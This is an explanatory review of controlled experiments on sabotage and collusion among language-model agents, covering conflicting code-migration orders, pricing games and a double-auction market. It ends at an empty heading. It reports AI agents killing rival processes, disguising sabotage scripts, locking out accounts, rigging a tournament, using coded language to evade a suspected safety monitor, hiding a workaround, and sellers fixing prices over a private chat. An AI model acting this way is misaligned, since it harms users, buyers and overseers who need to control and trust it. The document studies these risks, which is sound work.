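# Sabotage and collusion between language-model agents in controlled experiments

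## What the experiments test and the ideas needed to read them

Sabotage and collusion are two kinds of harm that can arise when several AI agents work in the same place. An agent sabotages another when it tries to damage the other's work. Agents collude when they cooperate at the expense of someone outside their group, such as the buyers in a market. In 2025 and 2026, researchers built controlled experiments to find out when language-model agents do either, and whether they do so without being told to.

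Two situations recur in these experiments. In the first, agents are given instructions that cannot all be carried out, and they may fight when they ought to cooperate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes three coding agents, each told to move the same program into a different programming language. In the second, the agents are sellers told to make a profit. They ought to compete but may cooperate instead, which would earn all of them more at the buyers' expense.

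*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how systems of several agents fail, classes sabotage as conflict and treats collusion as a separate category. It defines conflict as any outcome, among agents whose objectives only partly overlap, in which at least one agent could have done better without making any other agent worse off. Taken literally, this includes a price war between sellers, even though it benefits buyers, so the survey first distinguishes cases where people want the agents to cooperate from cases where they want them to compete.

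### What an agent is, and what experimenters change

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, over many steps, towards a goal that somebody gave it. Ordinary software around the model turns its output into actions, such as running a command, posting a price or sending a message, and feeds the results back as new text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, calls a system an agent only if it runs in a loop in which the model plans a step, acts with its tools and observes the result.

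A language-model agent learns about its situation only from the text it receives, which includes the opening instructions (the prompt), the results of its own actions, and any notes the software keeps for it. If nobody mentions other agents, it can discover them only from traces, such as a file that changed since it last looked or a change in a rival's price. These traces are enough to link the agents under Reid and colleagues' definition, which counts any channel through which one agent affects another, including a folder that both can write to.

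Researchers also count two running copies of the same model as two agents, because each has its own history. Many experiments use only such copies, all with the same set-up, which researchers call self-play. Self-play is inexpensive and simple, but every participant shares the model's quirks, so a market of five identical sellers may be a poor guide to one in which five firms bought five different products.

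Experimenters can change the instructions, including how far ahead an agent should look. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, make some sellers patient and others short-sighted by writing a longer or shorter profit horizon into the prompt. Experimenters can also change what each agent knows about the others. Keppo and colleagues give some sellers more of their rivals' past prices than others get. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, also vary the form of the information. Some of their agents read the raw market history and set one price every round, while others read a summary and give a probability distribution over prices, from which software draws the prices for the next 25 rounds.

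Experimenters can also change which channels the agents have. A private channel, or back channel, lets some agents exchange messages that the others cannot see. Anthropic ran its pricing game both with and without such a channel, using three to eight sellers who all bought at the same wholesale price. Finally, experimenters can swap the model itself. Changing one of these things while keeping the rest the same lets them draw conclusions about cause. If sellers with a private channel charge more than identical sellers without one, the channel is the likely reason. Experiments from different laboratories usually differ in several of these respects at once, so comparing them gives much weaker evidence.

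### Sabotage, collusion and the law

Sabotage is an action intended to undo, block or damage another agent's work, such as shutting down another agent's process to keep one's own version in place. Accidental damage is not sabotage, as when an agent overwrites a file without any sign that anyone else is using it.

When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces the outputs that would accompany planning in a person, and they claim nothing about understanding or intent. Purpose can be judged in the same way, without settling whether a program can have one, from what the agent wrote before it acted, what the action could have been for, and whether the agent continued once it had evidence of whose work it was damaging. The written reasoning is useful evidence but not proof. Keppo and colleagues look for suggestive patterns in their sellers' reasoning but don't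 treat it as an account of the mechanism. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, use "sabotage" more broadly, applying it to a model that spoils code in a test with no rival agent.

Collusion is cooperation among some agents that benefits them jointly and harms someone outside the group. The everyday meaning also includes a secret agreement and an intention to work together. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), Foxabbott and colleagues drop both requirements, because an open deal harms the victim as much as a hidden one and because researchers then don't have to settle whether software intends anything.

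A definition this simple has to be applied carefully, because sellers also cooperate in ways that hurt no one. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), which classifies the messages that seller agents send each other, counts a proposal as explicit collusion only if it concerns what the agents sell to customers and would harm outsiders. Price floors and agreements about who serves which customers qualify, but pooled orders to a supplier and talk about wholesale costs do not. Exempting talk about wholesale costs seems generous, since knowing that all their rivals pay the same amount could help sellers settle on a common price.

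Collusion is explicit when the agents agree to it in messages. It is tacit when it arises only from agents watching and responding to one another's actions, as when one seller posts a price of 20, another sees it and posts 20, and neither changes its price. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) makes much the same distinction, between a side channel and public market information. Usage varies, however. *Emergent Misaligned Communication* reserves "tacit" for hints and coded language inside messages, which the stricter usage would classify as explicit collusion.

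The line may also blur for reasons specific to AI. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that two agents can act alike because of a common cause, without communicating. For example, three copies of one model might all post 19.99 because they had the same training. Strictly, this is not tacit collusion, since no seller has responded to another, but buyers still pay 19.99.

Competition law usually bans explicit agreements on prices, but tacit collusion need not be "collusion" in the legal sense, as Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) explained to the European Commission in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*. An agreement is a distinct act that a court can identify and forbid. A shop that reads its rival's public price and matches it has made its own decision, and a judge could hardly order it to ignore that price when setting its own.

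Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of these legal overtones and write about high prices instead. A single seller can match a public price without doing anything objectionable, but the pattern across sellers is harmful. This is an interaction-level failure, a bad outcome produced by how agents respond to one another. It may not appear in a single-agent evaluation, where one model faces no other independent agent.

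### Three sellers and twelve buyers

The pricing experiments are based on Bertrand competition, a model in which sellers set prices and buyers choose the cheapest seller. Suppose three sellers each buy a product at 10 per unit. Twelve buyers each want one unit and will pay up to 20, and they split evenly between sellers who tie for the lowest price. If all three sellers charge 20, each sells to four buyers, makes 10 per unit, and earns 40 a round.

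If one seller cuts its price to 19, all twelve buyers go to it, and it earns 12 × 9 = 108 while the other two earn nothing. In a single round, undercutting is the better move, and the same reasoning applies to a common price of 19, then 18, and so on. The undercutting stops at 10, or one step above 10 if prices move in steps, because no seller can then gain by changing its own price alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. A price above the level that one-round competition would produce is called supracompetitive.

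The competitive price is easy to find when products are identical. When products differ, some buyers stay with a more expensive seller, so the competitive price is above cost and an experimenter has to calculate it before calling any price too high. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion* also calculates the monopoly price, which is what a single owner of all the products would charge. In the example, the monopoly price is 20.

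The calculation changes if the sellers meet for endless rounds and each follows a simple rule: charge 20 as long as everyone has charged 20, and charge 10 forever after any undercut. Game theorists call this rule "grim trigger", and Keppo and colleagues build their model on it. Undercutting now earns a seller 108 once and then nothing, while sticking to 20 earns it 40 every round. By the third round, sticking to 20 has earned more in total, provided that later money counts as much as money now.

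It usually counts for less. Write δ for the weight that a seller puts on the next round's profit, relative to the same profit in this round, so that δ lies between 0 and 1. Sticking to the agreed price is then worth

40 + 40δ + 40δ² + … = 40 / (1 − δ)

and the agreement holds if this is at least 108, which requires δ of about 0.63 or more.

An undercut of 1 is larger than it needs to be, though. At 19.99 the cheating seller still gets every buyer and earns almost 120, the entire profit of the market. Call that entire profit Π and let there be n sellers. Each earns Π/n a round under the agreement, and an undercutter earns practically Π, once. The agreement holds if

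(Π/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ Π

Π cancels, leaving 1 − δ ≤ 1/n, or

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The weight must be at least 1/2 for two sellers, 2/3 for three, and 7/8 for eight. Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same condition and explain that an agreement is harder to sustain with more sellers because each has a smaller share to protect and more of the others' customers to take. The condition does not depend on the size of the market, or on the agreed price as long as it is no higher than the monopoly price.

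If δ reflects only interest, three sellers can sustain collusion at any interest rate below 50 per cent a round, and eight sellers at any rate below about 14 per cent. No actual interest rate comes near those levels when a round is a day or a week, so impatience seldom prevents collusion.

Retaliation must be credible, and sellers must be able to detect cheating. Ivaldi and colleagues require that the sellers still want to carry out the punishment after somebody has cheated. Pricing at cost meets this requirement because a seller whose rivals all charge 10 gains nothing by charging a different price. In the model that Keppo and colleagues use, a seller with poor data on its rivals cannot reliably detect an undercut, so its threat to retaliate is a weaker deterrent and the sellers must be more patient for the agreement to survive.

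Even where all of this is in place, the condition shows only that a high price *can* last. When δ is large enough, prices of 20 and 17.50 can both last, and so can competition at cost. As Bichler and colleagues point out, repeated-game theory establishes which outcomes can exist, not which one the players will select. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) gives the large number of possible high prices as the reason economists think tacit collusion is hard to achieve. Three sellers who don't communicate have to converge on one price out of hundreds, whereas each player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma has only two moves, and the cooperative one is obvious.

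A private channel helps with this because it lets one agent propose a specific number. The channel doesn't change anyone's profits or bind anyone to an agreement, and a promise sent through it is no more credible than the threat of retaliation behind it.

A high price does not prove collusion either. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) warns that price levels alone cannot distinguish tacit collusion from ordinary market power, such as the power a seller gets from the layout of an electricity network. Its checks include looking at whether agents punish a deviation, and making the agents short-sighted to see whether the high price survives. An agent that merely added a customary markup to its cost might also charge 20, but neither check would indicate collusion.

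The algebra above assumed a game that never ends. If everyone instead knows that the market will close after round ten, sellers have no future profit to lose in that round, so they all undercut and the price falls to cost. Nothing that happens in round nine can change this, so they undercut in round nine as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the sellers can't sustain an agreement, however patient they are.

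This reasoning, called backward induction, requires each participant to know when the game ends, work through the argument, and be sure that all the others have done so too. A seller that expects its rivals to hold the price until round eight does well to hold it until round seven. Agents can therefore cooperate in a game of fixed length, but the 1 − 1/n condition does not explain why they do. Every experiment ends at some point, so the important difference is whether the agents were told when. An experimenter who wants the endless version can stop the game at random. If another round always follows with probability 0.9, that probability serves as δ.

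### Instructed, invited, or neither

The conclusions we can draw about a model from a bad outcome depend heavily on what the experimenters wrote in the prompt. Behaviour is instructed when they tell the agents to do it, for instance to fix prices with a partner. Such an experiment tests whether the agents can and will comply. The results are useful to anyone worried about a firm that would give such an order, but they provide almost no evidence about what the agents would do without it.

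Invited behaviour is less clear-cut, because the prompt hints at the harm without asking for it, for example by demanding victory at any cost. Sometimes the prompt neither asks for the harm nor hints at it, and the harm comes from how the agents carry out an ordinary task with ordinary tools. Bichler and colleagues aim for this in part of their study by using neutral prompts that do not ask the agents to coordinate on high prices. Keppo and colleagues also test prompts that explicitly tell agents to avoid collusion. *Colosseum* (2026) studies teams on a cooperative task whose agents can have hidden objectives, and in that setting the origin of the objective matters as much as the wording of the prompt.

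The boundaries are open to argument. Any shopkeeper would tell a pricing agent to "maximise your profit", so it seems wrong to call that instruction an invitation to collude. Adding a private channel with no stated use weakens this defence somewhat, because a seller that talks only to its competitors has few innocent things to discuss. The coding agents' instructions made a conflict certain, but they did not tell any agent to attack another and left the agents to choose how to act.

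## Three coding agents given incompatible instructions for one program

Anthropic's experiment used a backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. It was written in Python and sat on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that behaves like a separate physical one. Anthropic gave three copies of one Claude model a virtual machine each and told each copy to migrate the backend to a different language: Rust, Go or TypeScript. The agents worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model edit files and run commands. The agents started with no information about each other.

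The agents had administrator rights on the fourth machine, which hosted the backend, so they could change almost anything on it, including other people's accounts. The three instructions represented three users who had each asked for something different, and only one version of the backend could be in use at a time.

Anthropic ran 120 four-hour self-play episodes with each model. It names five models in its results: Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. The first two are the oldest and Mythos 5 is the newest.

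### From overwritten work to lockouts

The trouble began because the agents were installing different versions in the same place. Suppose the Go agent puts its backend into service first, and a few minutes later the Rust agent replaces it with a Rust version. The Rust agent doesn't know the Go agent exists, so this isn't sabotage. But the Go agent sees only that its work has disappeared, so it restores it, and the Rust agent then finds its own work missing.

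An engineer whose work kept being undone would consider several explanations, such as a colleague with different orders, a faulty script, an automatic process that restores old versions, or an intruder. All of the models that Anthropic tested quickly assumed that others were impeding their work on purpose, and began to sabotage them while protecting what they had built. TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* describes the agents as paranoid, which is about half right. Somebody did keep undoing each agent's work, but the agents were wrong about the reason.

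A mistake like this soon creates evidence that seems to support it, because an agent that shuts down a rival's program in self-defence gives the rival good reason to conclude that it is under attack. Automation makes this worse. At least one agent ran a watchdog, a small program that keeps checking which version is in service, and a rival can easily mistake a watchdog that reacts within seconds every time for a determined enemy.

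Anthropic describes the methods as increasingly aggressive, though it doesn't give a fixed order. Agents wrote scripts that repeatedly searched for competing processes and shut them down. An Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its Rust version as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's watchdog would leave it alone, and an Opus 4.8 agent disguised a process-killing script as a routine health monitor. Some agents planted harmful code that appeared to belong to another agent, which could set their two rivals against each other. In the most drastic step, an agent disabled its rivals' accounts or revoked their access so that they could no longer do anything on the server.

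Anthropic calls these methods "self-replicating malware", which may be an overstatement. The term usually means a program that copies itself from place to place, and none of the examples Anthropic lists is clearly one.

The label of sabotage, on the other hand, fits well. A script that searches for rival processes has no purpose except to stop them. Some agents also had a fair idea of whose processes they were. One Mythos Preview agent, considering whether to take away the other two accounts' rights, wrote that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed that harm against an endless contest that would leave the server unusable for everyone. The passage Anthropic published ends there, so it doesn't show what the agent decided. But the agent called the others colleagues, so it no longer took them for intruders, and it was still considering locking them out.

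### How the episodes ended

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. An episode ended by force when one agent locked the others out. It ended in passivity when two agents refused to continue, leaving the server to the third. It ended in a truce when all three agreed to a resolution, such as standing down. The remaining episodes were still unsettled at the end of the four hours.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did worst. Most of their episodes ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved at the end. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its 120 episodes.

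The 98 per cent rate has a margin of error of only a few percentage points because it comes from 120 runs, but all of them used the same scenario. The rate might be very different with another program, a fourth agent or damage that is harder to reverse, and more runs of the same scenario would not show whether it is.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog post about the experiments, points out that Anthropic had given the agents no way to message each other. To make a truce, they left notes in the project's text files and in commit messages, the short descriptions that programmers attach to each change in the code. In many of the successful episodes, they apologised for what they had done, removed their harmful code, explained that their orders conflicted, and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon"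 (a disguised background program), and added that its peers had behaved with integrity.

This is close to what a sensible employer would want from an agent that had already gone wrong. Asking for a human before building the cloaked daemon would have been even better.

The truce figure records only how an episode ended. It includes some Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 episodes in which one agent first won by force, then reversed the lockout, after which all three settled on a truce. Anthropic reports that the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict productively, and it does not consider these models strictly better at making peace than the other models.

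If the Rust agent locked the others out after 20 minutes, restored their access after 50 and agreed to a truce after 70, the results would look the same as if no agent had touched another's account. But the company that owns the server would have had two of its three agents locked out for half an hour, and would presumably then investigate. The agents could also repair this damage, since one command can restore a disabled account. They could not recover deleted customer records that had no backup.

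A useful second figure would be the share of episodes in which any agent used force at any point. A model could in principle score 98 per cent on both. Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly, so the newest models might look worse than the oldest on this measure.

### Settling the matter by tournament

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents ended their conflict by proposing and running a tournament that compared how well the application performed in each of the three languages. The losers then left the codebase to the winner.

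Three copies of one model with symmetrical but conflicting instructions have no obvious reason for one to give way rather than another. Each agent's task goes best if the other two stand down, but all three tasks fail if none does. The idea behind a contest is sound because it gives the agents an independent basis for choosing. Performance is a reasonable criterion, since speed is a common reason to move a program out of Python.

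But the Rust agent, which proposed the contest, had a stake in the result. In the part of its reasoning that Anthropic published, it wrote that all parties should agree on an objective criterion they could verify, and that Rust would probably win. It called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and its best honest route to putting its version into service. It then looked for measurements that would seem neutral enough for the others to accept but would still be likely to favour Rust. It also reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", which means choosing a measure because of who will win on it. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded gracefully, and gave up the migrations their users had asked for.

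The truce was clearly better for the server than more sabotage. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* judges it from the users' side and concludes that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed, because the agents' agreement left out the requirements of two of the three users.

The tournament denied the users a say in the decision. Two of them were going to be disappointed even if a manager had chosen, because the server could run only one version. But perhaps the Go user wanted Go because everyone on the team already writes it. A speed test wouldn't account for that, and the Rust and TypeScript agents had no way of knowing it. The agents that stopped and asked for a human left the decision to somebody who could find out. So a truce that ends without a migration may be a better result than one that completes it.

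The tournament comes close to collusion, since the two losing users were not party to the deal. It left them worse off than a referral to a human would have, but probably no worse off than several more hours of sabotage. Sellers who agree on a price can't offer that defense, because their buyers would have done better if the sellers had kept competing.

The Rust agent's conduct towards its peers is a smaller matter, and people often do the same in negotiations. Still, the other two agents were copies of the same model and could presumably have worked out that Rust would win. Anthropic doesn't explain why they accepted the test. Perhaps all three copies had the same idea of a fair test, in which case a rival from another developer might have refused or proposed a different one.

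Anthropic treats the tournaments as a warning about autonomy. It argues that as an agent's independence becomes more useful, people give up more oversight and corrigibility (an agent's readiness to let people stop or correct it). In the tournaments, three agents committed to a procedure that none of their users had approved, then followed it against those users' instructions.

### Why the agents escalated

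Anthropic suspects that whether agents can settle such a conflict by themselves depends partly on whether, before acting, a model considers what the others are trying to do and how they will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 behaved worst in the experiment and kept escalating in the name of their instructions. Anthropic attributes this to a recurring inability to consider the goals of others.

The other is how a model handles its independence. Developers want agents that get past obstacles without supervision, but the same habit can make an agent continue when it should stop and ask. In Anthropic's example, a person who tells an agent to buy new shoes has a size and a budget in mind, and an agent that follows the instruction literally may ignore both. Similarly, a user who asks for a Rust backend presumably does not want the agent to disable two colleagues' accounts to deliver it.

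The first explanation fits the successful truces, in which the agents came to treat the interference as the result of conflicting orders, but it fits the Mythos models less well. The Mythos Preview agent that wrote about "real colleagues" took the others into account but still considered a lockout. The Rust agent in the tournament understood very well what its peers would accept, and used that to get its own way. Being able to foresee how others will react can help an agent either make peace with them or beat them. Anthropic makes a similar point when it describes prosocial behaviour as independent of other capabilities.

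In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, puts more emphasis on overeagerness. He expects the problem to grow as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results. Increasingly subtle mistakes could then cause surprising conflicts, even where everyone is supposed to cooperate. He adds that training agents to resist exploitation by other agents may also make them more committed to their current goal, and so harder for people to correct.

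These explanations could both be true, but they suggest different remedies. If the agents fight because they don't realise that the others have legitimate orders, a sentence in the prompt about the other two agents should prevent most of the damage. The agents would still fight if the reason is that training has taught them to finish the job almost regardless of the harm, and the added sentence would show them from the start which agents to lock out. Anthropic reports no episodes with such a sentence in the prompt, so we can't tell from its results which explanation is closer to the truth.

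### A conflict built into the set-up

That missing comparison is the main weakness of the experiment. Anthropic gave the agents incompatible instructions and administrator rights, used copies of one model, and did not tell the agents about one another. Each of these choices could affect how badly things go, but Anthropic reports no condition in which it changed only one of them. It did make such a comparison in its pricing game. The migration experiment compares only models, and it shows that the choice of model makes a large difference in this situation. It doesn't show how much of the sabotage came from the situation itself.

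The agents' administrator rights probably account for much of the sabotage. On most servers, an ordinary user cannot stop another user's programs or disable another user's account. Without these rights, the agents could still have overwritten one another's work if they all had permission to install a backend, but they would have found it much harder to kill one another's processes or lock one another out. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* recommends that agents doing this kind of work should not have administrator rights. It also recommends rules outside the agents' control that halt the work and call a human when agents keep overwriting one another, and an independent check on whether the finished work is what the user wanted. It adds that a coordinator with real authority could have prevented the dispute by choosing one language before anyone started.

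This is good advice for anyone who runs agents on a shared server, but it is a weak objection to the experiment. Researchers can't test whether agents will do harm without giving them the means to do it. The objection would be stronger if Anthropic had claimed that the results show how often such fights occur.

The effect of using copies is harder to assess, because it could push the results in either direction. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 out of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name. Agents this similar may well choose the same method of sabotage at the same moment, and they may also find the same apology acceptable. Self-play could therefore exaggerate both the fighting and the truces, and the 98 per cent figure measures how well copies of Mythos 5 get on with each other. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more in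 their behaviour, since they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude models.

As for the charge that the situation is artificial, Anthropic states that a behaviour it had observed in real-world deployment inspired the experiment, but it gives no details. The behaviour may be one described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, a report on the model's safety and abilities published two months earlier, although Anthropic doesn't connect the two.

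In that case, Anthropic had set Mythos 5 agents to work on mathematics problems. A bug in the software that started them sometimes put several agents in the same working directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests. Many of the agents killed others sharing their directory and tried to avoid being killed themselves. They disguised the names of their processes, started decoys and wrote background scripts to shut down duplicates. Some adopted what they called a "disguised vocabulary" because they had wrongly concluded that an automatic safeguard was scanning their reasoning for certain keywords and killing their processes when it found them.

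This case answers part of the criticism by showing that a turf war doesn't require incompatible goals. Nobody had given the mathematics agents contradictory instructions, and one agent could have solved its problem without stopping another from solving a different one. They got in each other's way only because they shared a workspace and its limits. Agents in Anthropic's job-queue experiment also got in each other's way over a shared resource, but they didn't attack one another.

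Some of the mathematics agents mistook colleagues for a safety mechanism and tried to get round it. This is also more worrying than the coding agents' mistake, which was to take colleagues for enemies.

This is still only one case. Anthropic found it while monitoring most of the internal use of the model, and describes such fights as rarer than other kinds of misconduct that appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored outputs. That is reassuring about Anthropic's internal use at the time, but less informative about what happens when agents share a workspace, because presumably most of the monitored agents did not share one.

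*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that contradictory tasks and administrator rights rarely occur together in normal use. It therefore treats the experiment as a stress test, which can show how a conflict escalates and ends but not how often one will start, and warns against using the 98 per cent figure to predict what will happen in a real company. That warning is clearly right. However, the post gives no data to show that the two conditions rarely occur together, and this may become less true as firms let many employees send agents to work on the same systems, since it is not unusual for two employees to give conflicting orders.

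According to the post, Anthropic released no formal paper, appendix or code, which makes the experiment difficult for others to repeat exactly. Neither the post nor Anderson's essay adds new runs, so both rely on Anthropic's figures. An outside team could learn more by mixing models from several developers and telling the agents in half of the groups about one another than by running another 120 episodes of the same kind.

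### Did the agents hide the sabotage from their users?

VentureBeat's *Three Claude agents given conflicting orders sabotaged each other* also states in its headline that the agents "didn't tell users what they'd done". This would be a serious finding, because an honest report would at least let users repair the damage.

Anthropic's account of the experiment doesn't cover what the agents told their users. It describes agents writing about their own conduct only in the truces, when they confessed in the project's files and asked for a human. VentureBeat's summary also mentions independent evaluations in which models concealed harmful reasoning, and the headline's claim seems to rest on those.

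A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend. A process-killing script that looks like a health monitor is meant to fool other agents and their tools, but it would also fool a human administrator who skimmed the list of running programs. Similarly, only people who read commit messages would see an apology written in one.

Other tests of the same family of models give mixed evidence about whether they hide what they have done. Anthropic reports that all the Claude models it tested on its own infrastructure occasionally concealed that they had seen data they were not supposed to use. But when Mythos 5 got around a file restriction with a script that later deleted itself, which looked like an attempt to hide the workaround, it told the user about it in its final message. Anthropic could have settled the question for the episodes in the migration experiment by comparing each agent's final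 report with what the agent had done.

### Studies that plant a saboteur

The coding agents turned to sabotage while carrying out ordinary instructions. Several other studies, including *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025), deliberately plant an uncooperative agent in a group to test how well the group withstands it. *Colosseum* does something similar when it gives one team member a hidden objective.

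These studies measure resilience, meaning how much damage one bad member does and whether the others still finish their work. Because the experimenters decided in advance which member would be bad, the results can't show how likely a model is to become one.

Planting a saboteur lets researchers run the same group without it and attribute the difference to the saboteur. Anthropic's migration experiment has no comparable run without conflict. It also has no bystanders, since all three agents had a stake in the dispute from the beginning.

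The Mythos 5 truces may depend on all three agents being equally ready to apologise and to accept an apology. An experiment could test this by combining the two designs, putting two ordinary copies of Mythos 5 on the server with a planted agent that never does either. It would show whether the two copies still look for a truce or just lock the planted agent out.

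## Auction sellers given a private chat

In a double auction, each buyer submits a bid, the most it offers to pay, and each seller submits an ask, the least it will accept. A trade happens when a bid is at least as high as an ask. Most large stock exchanges work this way. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) set the price of each trade halfway between the bid and the ask, so a bid of 94 dollars and an ask of 92 dollars result in a trade at 93 dollars.

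Sellers can raise that price by agreeing on a minimum ask. Suppose one lot of metal costs its seller 80 dollars and is worth 100 to its buyer. At a price of 93, the seller gains 13 and the buyer gains 7. If the sellers agree to ask for at least 94, a bid of 94 can still trade, but at 94 instead of 93. If they agree on a minimum of 96, the buyer has to bid at least 96 to trade. Paying 96 instead of 93 moves 3 dollars from the buyer to the seller. If the buyer stays at 94, there is no trade, and the two sides lose the 20 dollars they could have shared.

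A minimum ask therefore works only if buyers raise their bids to meet it before sellers go below it. The twelve customers in the simple pricing game took the cheapest offer, but buyers in a double auction can wait for a better one.

### Five sellers of metal

Agrawal and colleagues put five buyers and five sellers, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in a simulated market for an unnamed heavy metal. Every lot cost its seller 80 and was worth 100 to its buyer. Each agent could trade one lot per round, for 30 rounds. The agents saw the current bids and asks and the past trades, and they kept notes from one round to the next. The first prices tended to steer a whole session, so the researchers drew opening bids at random between 80 and 85 and opening asks between 95 and 100.

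Each seller represented a different company and had instructions to secure the most profit by the end of the last round, while balancing high margins against making trades. Once a round, a seller could send a message to all the other sellers, who read it before they set their next asks. The buyers did not see these messages. The prompt gave no topic, and a seller could choose not to send a message.

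The researchers recorded asks, trade prices and profits. They also had a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, read each seller's written reasoning and score it from 1 (little or no coordination) to 4 (a great deal). They withheld the sellers' messages from the model to see how much collusive intent was evident from the reasoning alone. The model scored 500 samples ten times each and gave nearly the same scores every time.

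That makes the scores repeatable, but not necessarily accurate. A seller with a chat will probably mention the other sellers' messages in its notes, which could raise its score even if it hasn't agreed to anything.

### With and without the chat

The researchers ran ten sessions with the chat and ten without it. Coordination scores were higher with the chat, but the paper shows them only as curves and gives no averages. Sellers who could talk kept their average ask above 90, which Agrawal and colleagues treat as the competitive price, and their asks grew more alike over the session. Sellers who couldn't talk stopped asking for more than 90 after about ten rounds, although their reasoning still showed some signs of coordination.

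The effect on what buyers paid is less certain. The table gives the average trade price and the five sellers' combined profit in every condition, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. The last three rows come from a separate comparison in which some of the buyers were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model.

| Sellers | Trade price | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with chat | 90.52 (88.06–92.87) | 451 (381–521) |
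| GPT-4.1 without chat | 87.71 (86.18–89.69) | 613 (385–919) |
| Chat and an overseer | 86.24 (85.15–87.30) | 365 (258–481) |
| Chat and an urgent message from the CEO | 96.26 (95.84–96.60) | 378 (200–593) |
| Chat, overseer and urgent message | 96.16 (95.65–96.55) | 450 (326–579) |
| GPT-4.1, mixed buyers | 91.44 (89.57–93.22) | 603 (474–746) |
| Three GPT-4.1 and two Claude, mixed buyers | 89.37 (87.82–90.97) | 638 (452–812) |
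| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mixed buyers | 88.63 (86.33–90.97) | 536 (463–613) |

The average price was 2.81 higher with the chat. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts the true difference between about zero and 6. The chat probably raised the price, but ten sessions aren't enough to be sure. The evidence that it raised the sellers' asks is stronger.

The sellers' average total profit was lower with the chat than without it, though the interval for the sessions without it is so wide that the difference may be due to chance. If the drop is real, it is probably because the sellers held out too long. Dividing total profit by the average profit per trade gives about 43 trades per session with the chat and about 80 without, out of a possible 150. These estimates are crude, but they suggest that the buyers lost much more from missed trades than from higher prices.

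"Attempted collusion" is a fairer description of the sellers' behavior than "collusion". They tried together to keep prices up, and the buyers were probably worse off, including any who couldn't find a seller to trade with. But the definition used so far also requires that the group benefit, and on average the sellers did not.

### Is 90 the competitive price?

Agrawal and colleagues chose 90 because it is halfway between the sellers' cost of 80 and the buyers' value of 100. But supply equals demand at any price in that range, because five buyers each want one lot and five sellers each have one. Unlike in the simple pricing game, undercutting wins a seller no extra customers, because each seller can sell only one lot.

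Cahyono (2026) makes this point in *Sticky Collusion* after trying the same market with a newer model: no seller gains by undercutting, so nothing pulls the price back to 90. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) builds a similar distinction into a simulation of online shops. When there is enough demand for every seller, they don't face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by cheating on the others but all lose if everybody cheats. In theory, they have no use for an agreement.

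The sellers in the metal market could bargain collectively. If four of them accept 85, the fifth will struggle to convince a buyer that 95 is the going rate. A joint refusal to sell for less than 95 is more like a strike than an agreement to avoid a price war. It can still hurt buyers, but a price of 91 in this market does not show that competition has failed.

Language models may not reach the competitive price even in a market that has only one. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith with language models in place of people. They gave 11 buyers and 11 sellers different price limits, from 0.75 to 3.25, so that supply matched demand only at a price of 2.00, with six trades per round. The agents could not talk to each other. By the fifth round, Smith's human traders averaged 2.03. Over ten runs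 with each model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 2.24, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 1.82, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human result with 2.13.

The Gemini agents paid 12 per cent more than the competitive price without exchanging messages. In Agrawal's market, the sellers who chatted averaged less than 1 per cent above 90. Struski and colleagues therefore warn against inferring collusion from a high price unless the same models are known to reach the competitive price when not colluding.

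Struski's markets give a similar reason to doubt one of Agrawal and colleagues' signs of tacit collusion. When trade had stalled, some sellers cut their asks by a single cent, which Agrawal and colleagues interpret as a signal of willingness to cooperate. But most of the improved offers in Struski's markets were also one-cent steps, from both buyers and sellers. A one-cent cut is the cheapest way to have the best offer in the market, so a seller could make one without intending any signal.

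Neither doubt affects the comparison between the sessions with and without the chat. The sellers in both used the same model and faced the same costs and buyers, so any default tendency of GPT-4.1 should appear in both. The comparison can therefore show that the chat changed the sellers' behaviour even if the competitive price is unknown.

### Different models among the sellers

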